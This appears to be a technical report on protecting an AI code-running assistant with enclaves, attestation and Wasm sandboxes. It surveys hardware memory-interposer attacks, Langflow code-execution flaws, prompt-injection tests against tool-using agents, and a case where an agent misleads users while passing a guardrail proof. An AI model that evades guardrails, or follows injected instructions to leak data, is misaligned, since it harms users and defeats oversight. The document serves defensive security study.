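Large models usually run on GPUs, and an enclave on the main processor cannot protect data once it reaches a GPU's memory. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends protection to that memory but still depends on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor.

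A confidential virtual machine is probably the best fit for the chart assistant because it can run Python, pandas and the rest of the application unchanged. Its protection does not extend to a model running on another company's machines. The assistant described earlier sends the model only the user's question and the column names, so the sales figures stay inside the enclave. A design that included sample rows in the prompt would send some of those figures outside.

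### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose a retailer wants to send its sales figures only to an enclave that runs the published version of the chart assistant. The retailer's software, the client, can use remote attestation to check that the enclave is running that version.

1. The client chooses a random number n, called a nonce, and sends it to the enclave. It will never use this number again.
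2. The enclave creates a key pair. It keeps the private key in protected memory, computes d = Hash(public key, n), and asks the hardware for a report that contains d.
3. The hardware adds the enclave's measurement m and the version of its own firmware. It signs the report with an attestation key that only genuine hardware should hold.
4. The enclave returns the report and its public key. The host carries this message and may try to change it.
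5. The client verifies the signature and follows a chain of certificates back to the manufacturer. It checks that the firmware has the latest security fixes and that m is the measurement it expects. It then recomputes d from its own nonce and the public key it received.
6. If everything matches, the client encrypts the sales figures to that public key, and only the enclave can decrypt them.

Without the nonce, the host could replay an old report, perhaps one made before someone tampered with the machine. Without the public key in d, the host could attach its own key to a genuine report and read whatever the client sent.

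The client also needs to know which measurement to expect. It can compile the published source code and calculate the hash itself if the same source always produces exactly the same program. Otherwise it has to trust a hash supplied by someone else.

If the hardware and its keys are sound, a valid report proves which code the enclave loaded, but not that the code is safe. An enclave running a version of Flowise with a known flaw would still produce a valid report. The hardware measures the chart assistant before the model has written anything, so the measurement covers the Python interpreter and its sandbox but not the programs they will run.

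Tying the attestation report to the client's encrypted connection has proved difficult. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that secures most web traffic. The researchers tested seven ways of linking the two, and none prevented an attack in which the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The problem affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. It arises partly because an attestation report identifies the software but not the machine's location.

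### Proof-of-Guardrail

A company may tell users that every answer from its AI agent passes through a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's replies or actions. Users normally cannot verify this claim. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to prove it without revealing the company's private prompts.

The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program that handles everything going to and from the agent. The enclave loads and measures the wrapper, which then loads the private agent as secret data. For each request x and reply r, the wrapper obtains a fresh report containing

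d = Hash(x, r)

The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one calculated from the wrapper's public code, and hashes the request and reply. If everything matches, the published wrapper produced that reply to that request. The hash covers the conversation instead of a public key because the system isn't designed to hide the conversation from the developer.

The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 and AWS Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the agent's reply in another 100. Verification caught every change. This shows that the implementation works, but the test is modest, since hashes and signatures are designed to catch such changes.

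Generating replies and running the guardrail took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave. Each report added about a tenth of a second, and a user could verify it in 5 milliseconds. The hourly price of the machine rose 18.5-fold, from about one cent to 19 cents, mainly because the enclave keeps its whole software environment in memory and so needs a larger machine. The increase would probably be smaller for the chart assistant, because pandas already needs more memory than the very small comparison machine has.

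Jin and colleagues warn that their proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of the unsafe content in their tests. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source guardrail and design an agent whose replies get past it. In their example, a financial news agent misleads its users while presenting a valid proof.

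The main model and Llama Guard both ran on outside services. The wrapper's code shows which services it calls, but the user still has to decide whether to trust them.

The measurement does not cover the agent, which is the greatest difficulty for applications that run code. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail while the reports remain valid. The researchers suggest letting the developer supply only prompts, not executable code. This would not work for the chart assistant, whose purpose is to run new code, so it needs another boundary inside the enclave, between the model's program and the rest of the application.

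### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on enclaves that used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and TEE.fail record the encrypted traffic passing through it. According to The Hacker News (2025), Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally at first and later, at the flip of a switch, redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls.

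| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Memory generation | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Platforms attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the attacker gained | An SGX attestation key | Access to protected memory | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

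The attacker needs physical access to install the interposer. *TEE.fail* also requires control of the machine's operating system, which a server's operator already has. Earlier work estimated that recording memory traffic cost around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues recorded it for *TEE.fail* with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

The stolen attestation keys are more worrying than the loss of data from one machine, because an attacker with a key can sign a report for any software on any computer, including one with no enclave. The client's checks will pass because the key is genuine and belongs to a fully updated processor.

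*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that WireTap took less than 45 minutes to obtain a key. The researchers used the key to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain whose members keep a shared secret in enclaves, and received that secret. Chuang and colleagues used a stolen Intel key to defeat checks on NVIDIA's GPUs too. They passed off the attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own while running the AI workload without protection.

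These were demonstrations by researchers. When TEE.fail became public, there was no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack, according to The Hacker News (2025).

### Why repeated ciphertext gives data away

Current server processors encrypt memory deterministically. If E is the encryption function, K the key, a the address and P the data, the encrypted value, or ciphertext, is

C = E(K, a, P)

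The same data at the same address therefore always produces the same ciphertext (Keysight, 2025). The attacker cannot decrypt the ciphertext directly but can recognise it when it appears again.

Suppose a program marks each customer as solvent or insolvent by writing one of two values to a fixed address, and nothing else in that encrypted block changes. An attacker watching the memory sees one of two ciphertexts each time. If the attacker can get the program to process one customer whose status is already known, they can tell the status of every customer after that. A block full of random data is much safer because it almost never repeats.

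Cryptographic keys can leak in a similar way. Some signing programs repeatedly look up numbers in a small table, and the secret determines which entries they read. An observer who can recognise the encrypted entries learns part of the secret from each lookup. Programmers often write such code to take the same time whatever the secret is, but this doesn't help when the attacker can see which values the code reads. Chuang and colleagues needed only one signature to recover an Intel attestation key.

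The processor can prevent this by including a counter c that changes with every write:

C = E(K, a, c, P)

Writing the same data twice then produces different ciphertexts. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers worked this way, but it protected far less memory than a server needs. If a processor kept an 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block, 1 TB of memory would need another 128 GB for counters. The processor would also have to stop an attacker from restoring old counters, which takes extra work on each access. Intel gave up this protection when it extended SGX from 512 MB to 1 TB of memory.

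Intel has said that an update cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors. Software can reduce the leak by adding random data to each encrypted block, which SecurityWeek lists among the remedies for WireTap. This uses more memory, and developers would have to do it wherever their programs handle secrets.

Hosts can sometimes exploit deterministic encryption without an interposer. In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) used the hypervisor's ability to move a protected machine's memory pages. AMD's hardware re-encrypts each page for its new address, and by choosing those addresses they could work out what the pages contained. They recovered passwords and cryptographic keys using only software.

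### Is physical access out of scope?

Intel and AMD do not regard the interposer attacks as flaws in their products. Intel (2025) notes that its 2021 paper had already said its server memory encryption does not protect integrity or prevent replay against someone with physical access. Intel therefore assigned no CVE numbers to WireTap and Battering RAM, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the later attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

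Schneier replies that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Cloud companies offer enclaves to customers who don't want to trust the operator, who owns the building and so can reach the servers. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) notes that technicians, contractors and anyone who handles a server during delivery may also have the brief access an attacker needs. A government could compel a company to provide that access.

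The manufacturers did document this limit, but a customer who has heard only that an enclave protects data "even from the cloud provider" could easily miss it. An enclave is still useful against an intruder who takes over an administrator's account remotely, because that person cannot plug anything into the server. It offers much less protection against an operator willing to attack its own customers.

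Networks that let anyone contribute a machine are the most vulnerable, because an attacker can have unrestricted physical access to the server. WireTap recommended that such networks stop accepting arbitrary members based on attestation alone.

### Attacks and hardware changes in 2026

In September 2026, De Meulemeester and colleagues presented DDRop, a DDR5 memory interposer built from parts costing $159. It can make the memory module silently discard a write, so the old data stays in place. The encryption doesn't guarantee freshness, so the processor decrypts the old data normally and can't tell that it is out of date. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this was the first interposer attack to alter data on a fully updated TDX system, where earlier ones had only read it.

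After Battering RAM, Intel pointed customers to cryptographic integrity, a stronger setting on its newer processors. DDRop shows that this setting helps only in part. It prevents attackers from tampering with another customer's virtual machine, which is how the researchers read that machine's memory under the default setting. But under either setting, attackers can start a virtual machine of their own and replace its measurement with that of a trusted program. The hardware then signs a false report, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a key.

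Three other attacks published in 2026 target AMD processors and need no physical access, so the manufacturers' argument about scope does not apply to them.

- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the secret from which AMD's Milan generation of server processors derives its attestation keys. Each key depends on this secret and the firmware version, so an attacker who knows the secret can make an outdated machine appear fully patched.
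- *Mior* interferes with the processor's internal routing during start-up and leaves the table of page owners uninitialised. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports.
- *SKYFALL* recovers data that a confidential virtual machine has left in the processor's cache. AMD assigned it the identifier CVE-2026-40671.

Clients should therefore raise the minimum firmware version they accept whenever a manufacturer fixes such a flaw. This check is useless against a stolen root secret, so a careful client would have to reject the whole affected generation of processors.

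In October 2026 Intel announced that its upcoming Diamond Rapids server processors would be the last to support SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. The company will support existing SGX systems into the early 2030s and concentrate on TDX. A confidential virtual machine is probably the better choice for developers starting now, even though they would have to trust more code. The planned additions to TDX include protected connections to other devices and encryption that can withstand quantum computers, but neither would stop ciphertexts from repeating or ensure memory freshness. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now.

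Some services have started to check where the hardware is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show that a confidential virtual machine runs in a known data centre, and *TEE Anchor* lets an organisation vouch for its machines. A client can also keep a list of individual processors it accepts. These checks would expose a report signed with a key from a processor in someone's home, but the client then has to trust the data centre to guard its servers. The retailer would rely on the cloud company's locks and staff, but not on every administrator who can log in to the machine.

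## Can untrusted code be confined inside an enclave?

An enclave does not restrict the Python code that the model writes. If that code runs alongside the rest of the application, it may be able to read other customers' figures and the key that decrypts them. Developers can prevent this with a two-way sandbox, in which a Wasm runtime runs inside the enclave and the code runs inside the runtime. The processor protects both from the host, while the runtime stops the code from reaching anything outside its sandbox.

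The benefit of running Wasm inside an enclave depends on the type of enclave. An SGX enclave is part of an ordinary process, and hostile code inside it could write to the rest of that process's memory, so Wasm protects the machine's owner. A confidential virtual machine already separates its contents from the host, so Wasm there mainly protects the application's own secrets and its other customers.

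Ryoan, an early two-way sandbox, used Google's Native Client instead of Wasm. Ménétrey, Pasin and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Trusted Runtime for WebAssembly with Intel SGX*, note that developers had to adapt their programs to it and that it doubled the running time of a genetics workload. Wasm requires much less adaptation because compilers for many languages already produce it. Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*, compared software that hides the differences between enclaves from developers and found that the Wasm approach supported the most features.

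### How files and messages leave the enclave

*Twine* (Ménétrey and Pasin, 2021) puts a small Wasm runtime inside an SGX enclave and runs the SQLite database in it. The guest program can reach the operating system's files and network only through WASI, and the code that handles WASI requests runs inside the enclave.

1. The WASI code checks that the guest has permission to use that path.
2. An Intel library encrypts the data in 4 KiB blocks before it leaves the enclave.
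3. The enclave calls the operating system, which stores the encrypted blocks.
4. When the guest reads the file, the library decrypts the blocks and checks that nobody has altered them.

The host still learns each file's name, its approximate size and when the guest uses it. It can also replace a file with an older version without the library detecting it. A hospital using Twine should therefore not name files after patients, and it would need another way to detect an out-of-date list of allergies.

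SGX has no trusted clock, so Twine asks the host for the time and makes sure that each answer is later than the one before. The guest encrypts its network messages inside the enclave, and the host transmits them. Whoever sets up the enclave can restrict the guest to certain addresses, or remove low-level network access and allow only HTTPS.

*AccTEE* (Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues, 2019) uses a two-way sandbox so that a cloud company can charge customers for the computing they use and prove that the bill is right. It counts Wasm instructions, allocated memory, and input and output operations, according to *Research on WebAssembly Runtimes* (2024). AccTEE has no WASI layer, so requests go through JavaScript, which Ménétrey and colleagues consider slower and harder to confine. Its guests also rely on Emscripten, the compiler behind Pyodide's bridge to its host.

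Enarx was meant to run the same Wasm program in both Intel and AMD enclaves. It runs a modified copy of Wasmtime on its own small kernel. Programs running in it could use the network but still had no file system in 2023, according to Ménétrey and colleagues.

### Attesting the runtime and the guest

An SGX report measures the code that the enclave loads at the start, which in Twine is the runtime. The guest arrives later. Twine therefore hashes the Wasm module M as it loads and includes

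d = Hash(Hash(M), u)

in the report, where u is any extra data from the guest, such as a public key. A client who knows the right hashes can check both the runtime and the module. Twine's design also includes a hash of the security policy, so the client can check what the guest is allowed to reach.

For speed, Twine normally runs modules already compiled to machine code, and the checks that confine a Wasm program are part of that code. An attacker who writes the machine code by hand can leave them out. Ménétrey and colleagues suggest compiling inside the enclave (which is slower), using a separate enclave just for compiling, or having both sides agree in advance on a hash of the compiled file.

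Enarx relied on central services to distribute programs and establish trust. In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) object that participants may not want to reveal their code to a third party. Their system, 2cVM, runs Wasm components from several organisations in one AMD confidential virtual machine. The organisations first agree on a manifest that lists every component, the data it may read and who receives each output. Software inside the virtual machine locks the manifest and signs it with a key that the attestation report covers. The software then compares each component's imports with the manifest and rejects any component whose imports exceed what the manifest allows.

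For the chart assistant, the Wasm module would be the Python interpreter. Attestation still would not cover the programs the model writes later, but the attested limits on file and network access would apply to all of them.

### The measured slowdown

Thijsman and colleagues measured how much running time each boundary adds separately, and then how much both add together. The table shows the increase compared with an ordinary program in an ordinary virtual machine.

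| Task | Wasm alone | Confidential virtual machine alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying a matrix by a vector | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Looking up scattered rows in SQLite | About 100% | About 3% | About 100% |
| Classifying images | 12% | 20% | 14% |

Wasm caused most of the slowdown in the first two tasks, and the amount depended on how the program used memory. Reading data in order was as fast as in an ordinary program, but following pointers through data too large for the processor's cache took about 13 times as long.

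In the image test, adding Wasm made the confidential version slightly faster, but the comparison is biased in Wasm's favour. The ordinary program took about half as long when compiled with looser rules for floating-point arithmetic, which Wasm does not allow.

In Ménétrey and colleagues' tests, SGX slowed SQLite more than Wasm did. Wasm made it about 1.7 times slower on average, and moving it into the enclave slowed it by a further factor of 2.1. A server that set up encrypted connections handled 44 exchanges per second instead of 157. The financial company Credora used Twine to calculate credit scores from clients' private trading positions. One round for 522 clients took 4 minutes 51 seconds with Twine and 3 minutes 23 seconds without it, which Credora considered acceptable. AccTEE added at most 10%, but that figure covers only its accounting.

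None of these tests ran Python. Pandas often reads columns in order, which suits Wasm, but the Python interpreter follows pointers constantly. A developer would have to measure the chart assistant itself.

### Which projects are still maintained?

Twine is the most likely to stay maintained. Its developers merged it into WAMR, the Bytecode Alliance runtime they had built it on, so it does not depend on a research group to maintain a separate copy. However, it supports only SGX, which Intel will drop from its server processors after the upcoming Diamond Rapids generation.

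A new product should probably not depend on Enarx, though the evidence is mixed. FOSDEM's *WebAssembly + Confidential Computing* presented its first official release, after three years of work, as a huge milestone. But Profian, the company behind it, closed in 2023, and Enarx archived its collection of example programs in August 2024. Thijsman and colleagues now call Enarx "impractical to deploy" because its supporting services are offline and its documentation is out of date. The Linux Foundation's *Enarx* page still labels the project "Active" but scores its health at 45 out of 100, with only two active maintainers able to approve changes.

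AccTEE was a research prototype whose public repository, ibr-ds' *AccTEE*, has only six commits. 2cVM is newer but no closer to production. Nobody has formally audited it, and its prototype does not check the identity of the organisations that send it code.

### Omega

An operator could instead give every agent its own confidential virtual machine. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) found this impractical for large services. Each machine took about 18 seconds to boot, and AMD's technology allows only about 500 on one host. Storage was also slower than in an ordinary virtual machine, with 28% fewer random reads and 16% fewer writes per second.

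The researchers also simulated 10,000 agents handling about a million requests over 12 hours. With a confidential virtual machine for each agent, the median request waited 1.8 seconds to start, twice as long as with containers. The slowest 1% waited at least 38 seconds, more than 22 times as long as with containers.

The Omega system puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine. It uses AMD's privilege levels to separate the agents from the software that controls them. These levels let the most privileged code decide which memory the rest can use.

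| Level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A small trusted monitor | Sets the other levels' access to memory and measures the software that loads at start-up |
| 1 | The agent platform and orchestrator | Starts agents, checks their requests and handles storage, the GPU and the network |
| 2 | The agents and the language model | Use their own memory and ask level 1 for everything else |

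All the agents share level 2, so Omega also gives each one a separate address space. The language model runs on an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode.

Omega does not use Wasm, and its policies govern agents' messages rather than each line of code they run. If the chart assistant ran the model's Python in the same space as the agent, the Python could make any request the agent could. A developer should give generated code its own space or run it in a Wasm interpreter.

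Omega uses differential attestation to avoid checking everything for each request. Measuring and attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, so Omega does this once and keeps the results. For later requests, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the answer, which takes about 0.2 seconds. A proof made with Tamarin, a tool for checking security protocols, shows that a valid report means a genuine copy of Omega produced the answer. The proof assumes that the hardware's own reports are sound, and the Mior attack on AMD processors breaks that assumption.

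**Policy checks.** An agent must send every request to a tool or another agent through the orchestrator, which checks it against rules that the agent cannot read or change. The rules can limit which tools an agent calls, with what arguments and how often, or require the user's approval. For example, the chart assistant's policy could allow one email per request, and only to the user's own address. A check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a reply from the model.

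Omega keeps a tamper-evident log of each agent's start and finish, its requests and every policy decision. It encrypts the entries and numbers them with a trusted counter, so the host cannot change an entry or restore an old log unnoticed. Users receive the relevant entries with their answer.

### How strong are Omega's results?

Omega started an agent in about a tenth of a second, 181 times faster than booting a confidential virtual machine. It used about a tenth of the memory that separate confidential machines needed, and each step of an agent's work took 5% to 20% less time. The paper's claim that Omega matches the performance of non-confidential systems is generous, since its steps took 36% longer on average than in ordinary containers.

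More importantly, the prototype did not yet include the privilege levels, and the researchers also tested it without the trusted start-up process. They measured switching between levels separately and estimated that it would add at most 0.03% overhead. This suggests that the levels will have little effect on performance, but nobody has yet shown that they keep a hostile agent away from the orchestrator.

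To test the policies, the team adapted MCPSecBench, a set of attacks on agents that use tools. They wrote their own attacks and simulated the tools, then ran the tests ten times with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT OSS 120B.

| Attack | Success without policies | Success with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Sending private data out | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeating an action, such as a purchase | 90% | 0% |
| Reading forbidden files | 100% | 0% |
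| Using privileged tools | 99.5% | 0% |
| Changing the user's task, such as the amount of a payment | 100% | 0%, if the user rejects the change |

The researchers knew each attack when they wrote the policy against it. The zeros therefore show that Omega enforces its rules, but they don't show that a developer would think of the right rules in advance. The same policy engine would also have stopped these attacks if it ran on an ordinary server, but the enclave stops the cloud company from switching the engine off or changing its rules.

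Blocking an attack did not always allow the model to complete the user's task. The model made the correct tool call for 99% of requests under normal conditions and 71% after the attacker's text entered its context. Turning policies on raised the latter to 81%, because the error messages sometimes led the model back to the user's request.

Omega does not defend against physical, side-channel or denial-of-service attacks, so its threat model excludes a cloud company that installs an interposer like those in TEE.fail or DDRop.

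### Public data or medical records?

Suppose a company runs the chart assistant on its own server and uses only published population figures. It still needs the Wasm sandbox, because a hostile program could damage the server. An enclave would add special hardware, firmware checks and attestation to hide the data from the machine's operator, but the data is public and the company is the operator. The enclave might be worthwhile only if outsiders wanted proof of which software had produced a chart.

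Suppose a hospital rents a cloud server and uses the assistant to compare how long patients stay on different wards. An intruder with a cloud administrator's account could read the records on an ordinary server. The records also include letters from outside the hospital, which could contain a prompt injection. The enclave protects the records from the intruder, and the Wasm sandbox limits what an injected program can do, so the hospital has good reason to use both.

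The delay would probably be tolerable. If a calculation takes half a second and Wasm doubles that, the doctor waits another half second, which is less time than the model took to reply in Omega's tests. The model can also run inside the protected boundary. Bodea and colleagues found that the GPU's confidential mode reduced a small model's output by less than 3%, although they tested it at only one request per second.

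The hospital would still have to trust the cloud company's staff not to tamper with the hardware. If it already has its own secure server, running the Wasm sandbox there would be simpler and would not involve the cloud company.

Neither boundary checks the meaning of the program's permitted output. Thijsman and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile component could hide secrets there. For example, a chart might contain coded patient records. This matters little if the only recipient is a doctor who is already allowed to read those records. Before sending results to an outside researcher, the hospital should accept only a few totals from the program, refuse totals based on very few patients, and draw the chart itself. A program could also leak data by varying how long it runs, a problem Thijsman and colleagues leave to future work.

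### Links outside the attested boundary

In their May 2026 survey, Forough and colleagues found no broadly established framework that protects an AI agent from end to end. They compared seven systems against nine security goals. Omega was among the most complete, with direct protection for five goals and partial protection for the other four. None of the seven fully prevented side-channel leaks or fully ensured that messages and attestation reports were up to date.

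Tools and outside services are the most obvious gap. If the hospital's assistant sends a diagnosis to an outside coding service, the enclave no longer protects that diagnosis. The service could run in its own enclave, and AttestMCP, one of the systems in the survey, adds attestation to the connection between agents and tools. But an attested tool can still return false information or hostile instructions.

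An agent's long-term memory is also hard to protect. Many agents keep past conversations and documents in a vector store, a database that finds passages similar in meaning to a query. According to Forough and colleagues, none of the confidential computing frameworks in use protects these stores. Encrypting the files is not enough, because the store has to search the text and return the right passages to the right user. Omega encrypts its agents' saved state and can detect old copies, but Forough and colleagues still rate its memory protection as partial.

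Even when every message is encrypted, the host can see when an agent contacts a service and how much data it sends. A burst of requests to a cancer registry could therefore reveal something about a patient.

The problem grows when agents delegate work. The hospital's assistant might verify a second agent, which then verifies a tool, but the hospital has no standard way to check the whole chain. Attestation could identify the program at each step but not show that the second agent had asked the tool for only what the doctor wanted.

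## Who should be able to call a code-execution endpoint?

Attestation can show the hospital which program will receive its request, but that program still has to decide whether to act on it. A service that runs code should check four things about each request:

- **Who is calling.** Authentication answers this, for example with a password or a signed token.
- **Whether this caller may run code.** Authorisation answers this. A customer of the chart assistant may ask for a chart but has no need to submit Python.
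- **Where the code comes from.** The service can run a program that its owner stored earlier, or accept a new one in the request.
- **Where the code runs.** It can run in a sandbox, or with all the rights of the server.

A system that passes one check can still fail others. Cohere's Terrarium, for instance, had a sandbox but accepted code without a login. Langflow, the open-source tool in which Liu and colleagues found a flaw of this kind, has failed all four checks at different times.

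### Langflow's validation endpoint

People use Langflow to build AI agents and workflows by connecting components on a screen. Each component contains Python that a logged-in user can edit. *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025) describes remote code execution as a feature of Langflow, because it runs users' code on the server and by design has no sandbox.

The editor has a helper endpoint that checks a component's code for mistakes. In February 2025, Sunkavally found that it accepted code without a login and ran part of it. The endpoint defined the functions it received but never called them. However, Python calculates a function's default values, such as today's date, when it defines the function, so an attacker's code used as a default value would run during the check. This flaw became CVE-2025-3248.

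The developers merged a fix on 5 March and released it in version 1.3.0 on 31 March. The public record appeared on 7 April, and someone outside the company published a working attack two days later. The fix made the endpoint require a login, but the endpoint still ran code. Sunkavally noted that an ordinary user could still use it to gain the rights of Langflow's administrator, the superuser, though ordinary users could already run code on the server.

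### Why the same endpoint came back

A login check helps only if strangers can't easily log in. Langflow had an auto-login setting, on by default, so that people working alone didn't have to enter a password. According to Langflow's security policy, versions before 1.5.0 required no API key when this setting was on and treated every caller as the superuser. Version 1.5 began requiring a key, but another default setting skipped that check, according to Langflow's notes on the change.

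IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) describes an endpoint that gave any caller on the network a superuser token valid for 365 days. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) describes how a stranger could use that token to send code to the validation endpoint. On a default installation, anyone could therefore get the login that version 1.3.0 required. Both bulletins cover versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0.

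Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) says that an attacker needs no authentication to exploit CVE-2026-0768. OSV's *CVE-2026-0768* (2026) gives 1.4.2 as the last affected version, which already had the login check. But default Langflow installations before version 1.5 asked callers for no key, which probably explains why the attack needs no authentication. Researchers reported the vulnerability in July 2025, and it still had no fix when the Zero Day Initiative made it public on 9 January 2026.

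CVE-2026-0770 concerns the same endpoint, and its record covers versions up to 1.7.3. Vaghela, in *Langflow AI Untrusted Control Sphere Remote Code Execution*, writes that the attack works without a login whether auto-login is on or off. That conflicts with Sunkavally's account of the 2025 patch and with IBM's *Code Injection Vulnerability in Code Validation Endpoint* (2026), which describes the same behaviour as open to logged-in users. The auto-login explanation seems better supported because it accounts for both the patch and the later attacks.

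Langflow 1.10.1 removed the cause of the vulnerability by making the endpoint only compile the code, which reveals syntax errors without running anything. Resecurity's *Exploiting Langflow's validate_code() Endpoint for Remote Code Execution* dates this fix to 18 June 2026, more than 15 months after the developers merged the login check. IBM lists every version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 as affected, so the narrower range in the CVE-2026-0770 record does not mean that 1.8 or 1.9 is safe.

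### Public flows that accepted private code

A Langflow user can share a flow through a link that lets visitors chat with it without an account, so the endpoint behind the link cannot require a login. The researcher who reported CVE-2026-33017 writes on HackerNoon that he found the vulnerability by comparing this endpoint with the one the editor uses. The editor's endpoint has an optional field that lets a logged-in user send an unsaved draft of a flow to test it. The public endpoint accepted the same field, so a visitor could send a different flow containing their own Python, and the server would run it.

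Adding a login would have broken the feature. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* (2026) instead recommends removing the field, so that visitors can run only the flow its owner stored. The endpoint lacked a check on where the code came from, rather than on who was calling it.

Users then had trouble finding out which version was safe. The release notes for 1.8.2 and the US National Vulnerability Database both indicated that 1.8.2 contained the fix. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, could not find the fix among that version's changes, so they tested it with a published attack, which worked. When they reported this on 26 March, the first version with the fix, 1.9.0, was not yet out, so they recommended a nightly development build.

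In June the developers published CVE-2026-48519, about the same public endpoint. vuln.today's *Langflow CVE-2026-48519* (2026) reproduces their advisory and gives 1.9.2 as the fixed version. The advisory doesn't explain how a visitor's code could still run after 1.9.0. Its error trace passes through the same functions as the March flaw, some at the same line numbers, so the researcher may have tested code from before the first fix. Operators would still be wise to assume that 1.9.0 and 1.9.1 are vulnerable.

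| Flaw | What was open | What the fix changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | The validation endpoint ran code for anyone | Version 1.3.0 required a login | The endpoint still ran code, and auto-login let anyone in |
| CVE-2026-33017 | The public endpoint ran code that visitors sent | Version 1.9.0 blocked the published attack | The developers list the same endpoint as vulnerable until 1.9.2 |
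| CVE-2026-48519 | The same public endpoint | Version 1.9.2 closed it | Stored flows still run without a sandbox |
| CVE-2026-0768 and CVE-2026-0770 | The validation endpoint again | Version 1.10.1 stopped it from running code | Logged-in users can still run code elsewhere in Langflow |

### How soon did attacks follow?

The best evidence comes from honeypots, deliberately vulnerable servers that record what attackers do. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the first attack on its honeypots came about 20 hours after the advisory appeared on 17 March. Less than five hours after that, an attacker was copying environment variables in search of passwords and keys. Sysdig recorded attacks from six IP addresses in the first 48 hours, though some of these probably belonged to the same operator.

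Sysdig concludes that the attackers worked from the advisory alone, because no public attack code existed on GitHub. But *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow* (Levin, 2026) had described the flaw and the form of the request on 10 February, five weeks earlier. Sysdig also set up its honeypots only after the advisory appeared, so it could not have recorded an earlier attack. Attacks therefore began no later than twenty hours after the advisory, and some may have begun before it.

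Either way, even an operator who installed 1.8.2 within the hour would have remained vulnerable, and Sysdig puts the usual time to install a patch at about 20 days. Blocking the public endpoint or turning off sharing would have worked immediately.

Attackers later returned to the validation endpoint. Resecurity dates the first observed attacks on CVE-2026-0770 to 27 June 2026, nine days after the fix, and counts more than 220 attempts from 64 addresses before the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. A post by the monitoring service KEVIntel, reproduced by Intruder, gives lower figures of 137 attempts from 46 addresses. According to the post, requests aimed at this flaw overlap with those aimed at CVE-2025-3248, so it is uncertain which one an attacker was targeting. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-0770 (GCVE-0-2026-0770)* (2026) records the CISA listing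 on 21 July, with a deadline for federal agencies three days later. Indusface's *CVE-2026-0768* reports a sharp rise in attempts on that flaw in late August, more than seven months after publication.

### What a logged-in caller can still do

Langflow also has an assistant that writes new components from a description in plain English. Before version 1.9.0, the assistant ran the model's code on the server while checking whether the code was valid. Averlon's *CVE-2026-33873* gives this flaw a score of 9.9 and explains that an attacker needs access to the assistant and some influence over what the model writes.

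A malicious employee with a valid login could use the endpoint to cause harm. An honest one could cause the same harm by having the assistant read a document that contains a prompt injection. Requiring a login can't prevent either, so the generated code needs a sandbox.

Checking the code has not been a reliable substitute for restricting who can call the endpoint. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution* describes weaknesses in how Langflow versions up to 1.10.3 scan generated and custom components, which let logged-in users run forbidden code. Langflow's Python interpreter component permits only the `math` module by default, but according to IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection*, the component left all of Python's built-in functions available, including the one that imports other modules.

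Authorisation can fail even when authentication works. Corgea's *Authenticated Users Can Read, Modify, and Delete Any Flow* describes a function that, when auto-login was off (the safer setting), looked up flows without checking who owned them. Any authenticated user could read another user's flow, including the keys stored in it, or change how that person's agent behaved.

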